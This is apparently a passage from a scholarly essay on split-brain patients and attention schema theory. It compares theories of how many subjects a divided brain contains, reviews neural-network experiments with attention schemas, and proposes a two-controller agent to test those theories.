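| Higher-order | Systems that represent their own perceptions | Two, or one if only the left does this | For one: the right hemisphere judges its own perceptions accurately |
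| Nagel | Minds, if anyone can count them | No whole number | All the measures agree |
| Schechter | Minds and persons separately | Two minds, one person | For one person: each hemisphere treats the other as someone else |
| Partial unity | Experiences that go together | No clean division into subjects | The hemispheres turn out to share no experiences |
| Bayne | Streams of consciousness | One, switching sides | Both hemispheres are conscious of different things at once |
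| Pinto, de Haan and Lamme | Agents that control the body | One | The hemispheres make unrelated choices at the same time |
| Attention schema, one shared schema | Whoever the models represent as aware | One | Each hemisphere can report only its own focus of attention |
| Attention schema, two schemas | Whoever the models represent as aware | One, two or no fixed number, depending on the models of the self | Each hemisphere reports both foci as its own |

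De Haan and colleagues suggest having each hemisphere choose one of four things to imagine, which would distinguish between several of these views. Two independent choosers with no favourites would agree on about 25 per cent of trials, or 10 out of 40. A single chooser would always agree with itself, but if the scanner read each hemisphere correctly 70 per cent of the time and its errors were random, the two readings would match on only about 52 per cent of trials, or roughly 21 out of 40. The hemispheres may share favourites, so researchers should also compare the left hemisphere's choice on one trial with the right's on another, to see how often they match by habit. Unrelated choices would count against Pinto, de Haan and Lamme's view. Matching choices would be less informative, since a signal through the midbrain could coordinate two agents.

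Evidence that each hemisphere makes its own choices would not test attention schema theory separately from the others, because a hemisphere might make choices without any model of its attention. Researchers would need a patient in whom information about objects is divided differently from information about attention. For example, neither hemisphere might be able to identify what the other sees, while both can correctly report where attention is on both sides and treat it as their own. Under integrated information theory, there would probably still be two subjects, and a workspace theorist could count two with respect to the objects. Attention schema theory would give good reason to count one.

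Patients with anterior callosotomies could show the reverse. Their hemispheres can usually share what they see, so workspace theory would lead us to expect one subject. But if each hemisphere reported only its own focus of attention, we would have to take seriously the possibility of a second schema under attention schema theory, which most rival theories give no reason to expect.

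## Artificial systems with partly separate attention controllers

Researchers can switch off an artificial network's attention schema to see whether attention still works, or cut the connections between its two halves one at a time. They cannot do this with a person's attention schema or the fibres of a patient's callosum. Since 2021, several groups have built networks with an attention schema and compared them with networks that lack one. Most of these experiments test whether controlling attention requires a schema, and they provide little evidence about how many schemas a divided system has. To study that, researchers would have to build an agent with two attention controllers and weaken the connection between them.

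### A map of the spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network to play catch on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. A ball fell one row per step for 10 steps, first diagonally and then straight down, so its starting position did not reveal where it would land. Random noise turned about half the pixels black, except inside a three-by-three window that served as the agent's "spotlight" of attention.

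On each step the agent moved the window and a paddle by one pixel. It gained half a point if the window contained the ball and lost half a point otherwise, so perfect tracking earned 5 points. It also gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 for missing it.

The attention schema was a second grid that showed where the window was but nothing about the ball. After 150,000 training games, agents with this grid kept the ball in the window on about 8.5 of the 10 steps (a tracking score of about 3.5) and caught about 70 per cent of the balls with the paddle (a catching score of about 0.8). Comparison agents, which trained with the second grid switched off, kept the ball in the window on about 5.4 of the 10 steps (a tracking score of about 0.4). Agents that had learned with the grid also did much worse when the researchers switched it off afterwards.

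Wilterson and Graziano argue that the benefit of giving an agent the position of its own window was not obvious in advance, because the comparison agents had the same information from the window itself, which showed up as a clear patch in a noisy picture. They concede that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to manage without the grid. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim about control, that a schema makes it easier. The schema was also very simple, since it was always correct and described only a position.

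### A schema that nobody built in

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. They kept the game but replaced the accurate map with a grid containing a black square. The square started in the same position as the window, but the agent could then move it independently.

| Agent | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
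|---|---|---|
| Free square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Accurate map | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Free square, with its moves randomised after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent with the free square did as well as the one with an accurate map, although its square did not copy the window. A separate network could work out the window's exact position from the square alone 61 per cent of the time. Much of this accuracy came from the rules of the game, since the square and the window started together and both moved down one row per step. Even when the square moved at random, the network was right 40 per cent of the time. The better evidence that the square gave a useful hint about where attention was directed is that giving the network the square as well as the picture raised its accuracy from 60 to 81 per cent.

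The hint helped most at moderate noise levels. If every pixel outside the window is black, the window is easy to find and a schema adds little. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Their agents also lacked the memory of earlier frames that the 2021 agents had, and the square may have partly substituted for it.

If hints are enough, a split-brain patient's hemispheres could more plausibly share a model of spatial attention by exchanging only rough information about location. But a falling ball represents only a small part of what people attend to.

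### Networks that judge one another's attention

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) switched from spotlights to transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. In a transformer, attention is a set of weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of the others. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that this is very different from attention in the brain, but argue that both give selected information more influence on behaviour.

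All the networks learned to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The schema networks also learned to predict their own attention, while the comparison networks did not. Each network then learned to distinguish another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

Accuracy was 80.9 per cent when both networks had a schema and 52.8 per cent when neither did. It was 70.6 per cent when only the observed network had one, and 54.6 per cent when only the judging network did. On average, a schema in the observed network added about 22 percentage points, and one in the judging network added about 6. Having a schema seemed to make a network somewhat better at judging others and much easier for others to judge.

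The schema networks were no better at sorting pictures or at learning to sort new ones. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to tasks about attention and did not come from having a more complex network. However, the schema networks also had a component that switched off some of their attention weights, and the judging task used these edited patterns, while the comparison networks' patterns were unedited. A pattern with many zero weights might be easier to distinguish from a scrambled one even if the network had never learned to predict its own attention. A network that edited its attention without predicting it would have been a better comparison.

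### Newer schemas, and what they show about experience

In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, a 2025 successor, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues added to transformers a module that compresses their attention patterns into a limited set of codes. The module reconstructs the patterns from these codes and uses the result to adjust the network's attention. The researchers treated the codes as the schema and compared the modified network with an ordinary transformer.

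The benefit depended heavily on the task. One test used the same pictures of dots for two tasks, detecting equilateral triangles and deciding whether most of the dots were in the upper half, and the module raised accuracy from 78.7 to 96.7 per cent. When the tasks were to detect different eye diseases, accuracy was 83.44 per cent without the module, 83.46 with its best version and 75.6 with another. The module helped consistently against one method of altering pictures to fool a network but gave mixed results against another. The ordinary transformer lacked the module's extra components, so some of the gains may have come from those components rather than from modelling attention.

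When an attention schema is useful to a network, that is evidence about the control of attention. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their agent is conscious. It has a simple version of some of the information that, according to their theory, leads people to believe they have experiences, but it can't think about that information or report it. Even under attention schema theory, the "no" seems stronger, because the closest thing this agent has to a model of itself is three pixels showing its paddle.

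Sushrut Thorat, who worked on the agent with the free square, and Paras Chopra make a related point in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026). They conclude from experiments on people that awareness is linked most clearly to the control of attention. They add that such links constrain a theory of consciousness but do not explain consciousness. A complete theory would also have to explain why experience has the character it does and why people find it so puzzling, which an agent's score in a game of catch cannot do.

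### Two painters and one picture

The documented artificial system closest to a split brain may be the pair of networks in the final experiment of a paper by Farrell and colleagues, last revised in August 2025. The two networks coloured the same picture. On each turn, both chose pixels to paint, and each had access to what the other had painted earlier but not to its current choice. They shared a record of who had painted what and a single reward, but each had its own attention and made its own choices.

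The reward on each turn was

0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

If the pair painted 40 new pixels without overlapping, they earned 20 points. A single overlapping pixel reduced the score to about 7.4. To score well, each network therefore had to predict where the other would paint.

Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04 points, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without a schema. The average overlap per picture was 54.5 pixels for pairs with two schemas and 57.8 for pairs with none, so the schemas improved coordination but left it far from perfect.

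In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema painted few pixels, while its partner painted more and more as training went on. Farrell and colleagues think the schema made that network easier to predict, so its partner could paint more without much risk of overlap. The two hemispheres of a split-brain patient might also coordinate well because each can predict the other. If so, the patient's smooth behaviour would be poor evidence of a single controller.

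The comparison is limited because the painters are two cooperating agents, not two parts of one agent. The transformers that Saxena and colleagues built are closer in that respect. In the picture experiments, every layer had a module that adjusted its attention, and all the layers contributed to one answer. But each layer works on the output of the one before, so the layers are more like stages of one process than like two hemispheres working side by side.

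### An agent with an adjustable link

A better model of a split brain would put two controllers in one agent. The display could have a left and a right field, each a noisy grid with its own movable three-by-three window. Each half of the network would receive only one field, but both would contribute to a single response. A link would carry signals between the halves. At a strength of 0.7, for example, it would let 70 per cent of them through and replace the rest with signals from unrelated trials.

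Replacing signals would be a fairer test than silencing them. When Piefke and colleagues removed the square from their trained agent, its tracking score fell to −0.82, compared with 0.93 when they only randomised the square's moves. The agent had never encountered an empty grid, so part of the larger drop probably came from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

The experiment would compare three versions of this agent, which correspond roughly to three ways a split-brain patient's attention might be organized: with a single controller, with a shared schema, or with two schemas.

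- **One controller:** a single command moves both windows together, and one schema describes them.
- **Shared schema:** each half controls its own window, and both halves use one schema that shows both windows.
- **Two schemas:** each half controls its own window and has its own schema, which receives information about the other window only through the link.

The shared schema has to stay connected to both halves when the link weakens, or the second version would turn into the third. That connection gives the halves another way to exchange information. On a 10-by-10 grid, a three-by-three window has 64 possible positions, so the schema could pass on six bits about each window at every step. A controller might learn to signal what it had found by moving its window to a particular position, an artificial form of cross-cueing. Researchers could detect this by scrambling the schema's information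 about one window and checking whether the other half lost information about objects.

Researchers would first train each agent with the link at full strength, mostly on tasks where both windows should be at the same height. They would then stop the learning, weaken the link and test the agent, which would resemble testing a patient soon after surgery. Testing the agent again after further learning would resemble testing the patient years later. An agent trained with a weak link from the beginning would be more like a person born without a callosum.

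#### The four tests

The human tests should transfer to a network without much difficulty. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a single network that orients attention, performs visual search and filters out distractors.

In a search task, the agent looks for one target among eight items, four in each field. If the items are in matching positions, even the agent with one controller inspects two at a time, because its windows move together. It needs 2.5 stops on average, the same as two independent scanners. A halved search slope would therefore show that two windows were working at once, but not that they had separate controllers.

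The test becomes more useful if no two items are in matching positions. The agent with one controller then needs 4.5 stops. Two controllers need only 2.5 if they move their windows independently, but strongly linked controllers might keep moving them together because they learned to.

In the divided-cue test, each half of the agent sees an arrow pointing up or down, and a target then appears high or low in one of the two fields. Suppose the agent takes 10 steps to respond after neutral cues and 6 when both arrows correctly point the same way. If the arrows point in different directions, a single controller should still average about 10 steps, because following one arrow speeds its responses to targets in that field and slows them equally in the other. Two controllers should also take about 10 steps when the link between them is strong, if their signals interfere with each other, but closer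 to 6 as the link weakens. With a shared schema, this improvement might be smaller, because each controller would still have information about the other field and might act on it.

A faster response after a cue doesn't prove that a controller moved a window. UCSB's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* reports that a network can develop covert attention, attention that shifts without eye movements, just by learning to do a task well, with no special module for it. In this experiment, though, researchers could check directly where each window went.

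In this test, the two halves each memorise a list of positions at the same time. Suppose they share a memory with room for 12 items, and excess items overwrite others at random. If each half has 4 items, both remember everything. If one has 4 and the other has 12, only three-quarters of the items fit, so the half with the short list remembers about 3 of its 4. This would happen in all three versions, however weak the link. If each half had its own memory for 6 items, it would remember all 4 regardless of the other list. The result would therefore depend on how the memory was arranged, not on the number of controllers.

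In the cross-report test, each half uses its own pointer to show where both windows are. As in the test proposed for patients, a sudden flash sometimes pulls one window away from its cued location. If the halves share a schema, both should locate both windows even without the link, but if there are two schemas, each half should gradually lose track of the other's window while still locating its own.

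Chance accuracy is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent, but this is too low a standard because regularities in the game meant that the randomly moving square revealed the window's position 40 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore compare each agent's reports with what it could infer when its schema contained scrambled information.

| Test, as the link weakens | One controller | Two controllers, shared schema | Two controllers, two schemas |
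|---|---|---|---|
| Search, matching positions | 2.5 stops throughout | About 2.5 throughout | About 2.5 throughout |
| Search, different positions | 4.5 stops throughout | Falls towards 2.5, perhaps slowly | Falls towards 2.5 |
| Arrows in different directions | No average gain | Some gain, perhaps less than with two schemas | Gain approaches that from matching arrows |
| Longer list on the other side | Worse if memory is shared | Worse if memory is shared | Worse if memory is shared |
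| Report of the other window | Stays accurate | Stays accurate | Falls to what the half can guess |

Only the cross-reports clearly distinguish one schema from two. Researchers know how many schemas they built into an agent, so running the tests on it would show whether the tests work. If the tests got that number wrong, nobody should trust them to count the schemas in a patient.

Even if an agent were wired with two grids, it could learn to use one for both windows and ignore the other, just as Piefke's agent used its square in a way nobody had specified. So the researchers would need to measure what each grid contained at each strength of the link.

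### Lessons for artificial systems

Whether an artificial system's attention is unified depends on which function one means. The proposed agent, for example, could have separate windows, a common memory and a single response. The codes in Saxena's transformers suggest that a schema can also be shared for some purposes and divided for others. One network used its codes in significantly different ways for photographs of everyday objects and for house numbers (p = 0.0052). Another showed no significant differences between eight tasks that all used pictures of eyes. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that its codes were fully shared, and having different codes within one module is not the same as having two schemas. But the number of schemas could depend on the task and on how finely one divides them.

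The word "attention" can also mislead. Each transformer in Farrell's experiments had six "attention heads", which calculate separate sets of weights, but this is no reason to count six controllers, let alone six subjects.

A single spoken report would not establish the number of subjects either. Graziano and Webb say that one could remove the language system from their imagined robot without removing its models. If an engineer connected speech to only one of the proposed agent's two schemas, the agent would describe one focus of attention even if it had two. Connecting speech to both would not necessarily help, because training could teach the agent to describe one focus or two regardless of what its schemas contained.

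Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, propose checking what the most advanced AI systems report about themselves against how they model their own attention. They claim that the largest models can already observe and control their attention to some extent. Such a check would be better than taking the reports at face value, but it would have to look for models of attention that never reach the system's text output. Otherwise, it would repeat the mistake of asking only the left hemisphere.

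A shared output can hide separate control in the same way. Each mixed pair of painters earned a single reward, which was only slightly lower than the reward for pairs with two schemas. That reward didn't reveal that one network was painting very little and the other a great deal. Farrell and colleagues found this by counting each network's pixels, which was easy because they knew there were two networks. With an unfamiliar system, an investigator would first have to identify the boundaries between controllers.

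That is easier in a network than in a patient, because designers can inspect every connection. They can also copy a trained agent and weaken the link in only one copy, so that the two differ in nothing else. No split-brain patient has such a close comparison. Even BT and the patients with complete cuts differed in their epilepsy, their histories and the time since their operations.

But the analogy is weakest on what makes split-brain patients so puzzling, which is that almost everyone counts each patient as one subject before surgery. Farrell's painters were separate from the start, and no one has divided any of these networks after it had worked as a unified system. Weakening the link in a trained agent would come closer. However, few people think such an agent was a subject to begin with, so the experiment could show how control and self-description separate, but not whether one subject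 had become two.
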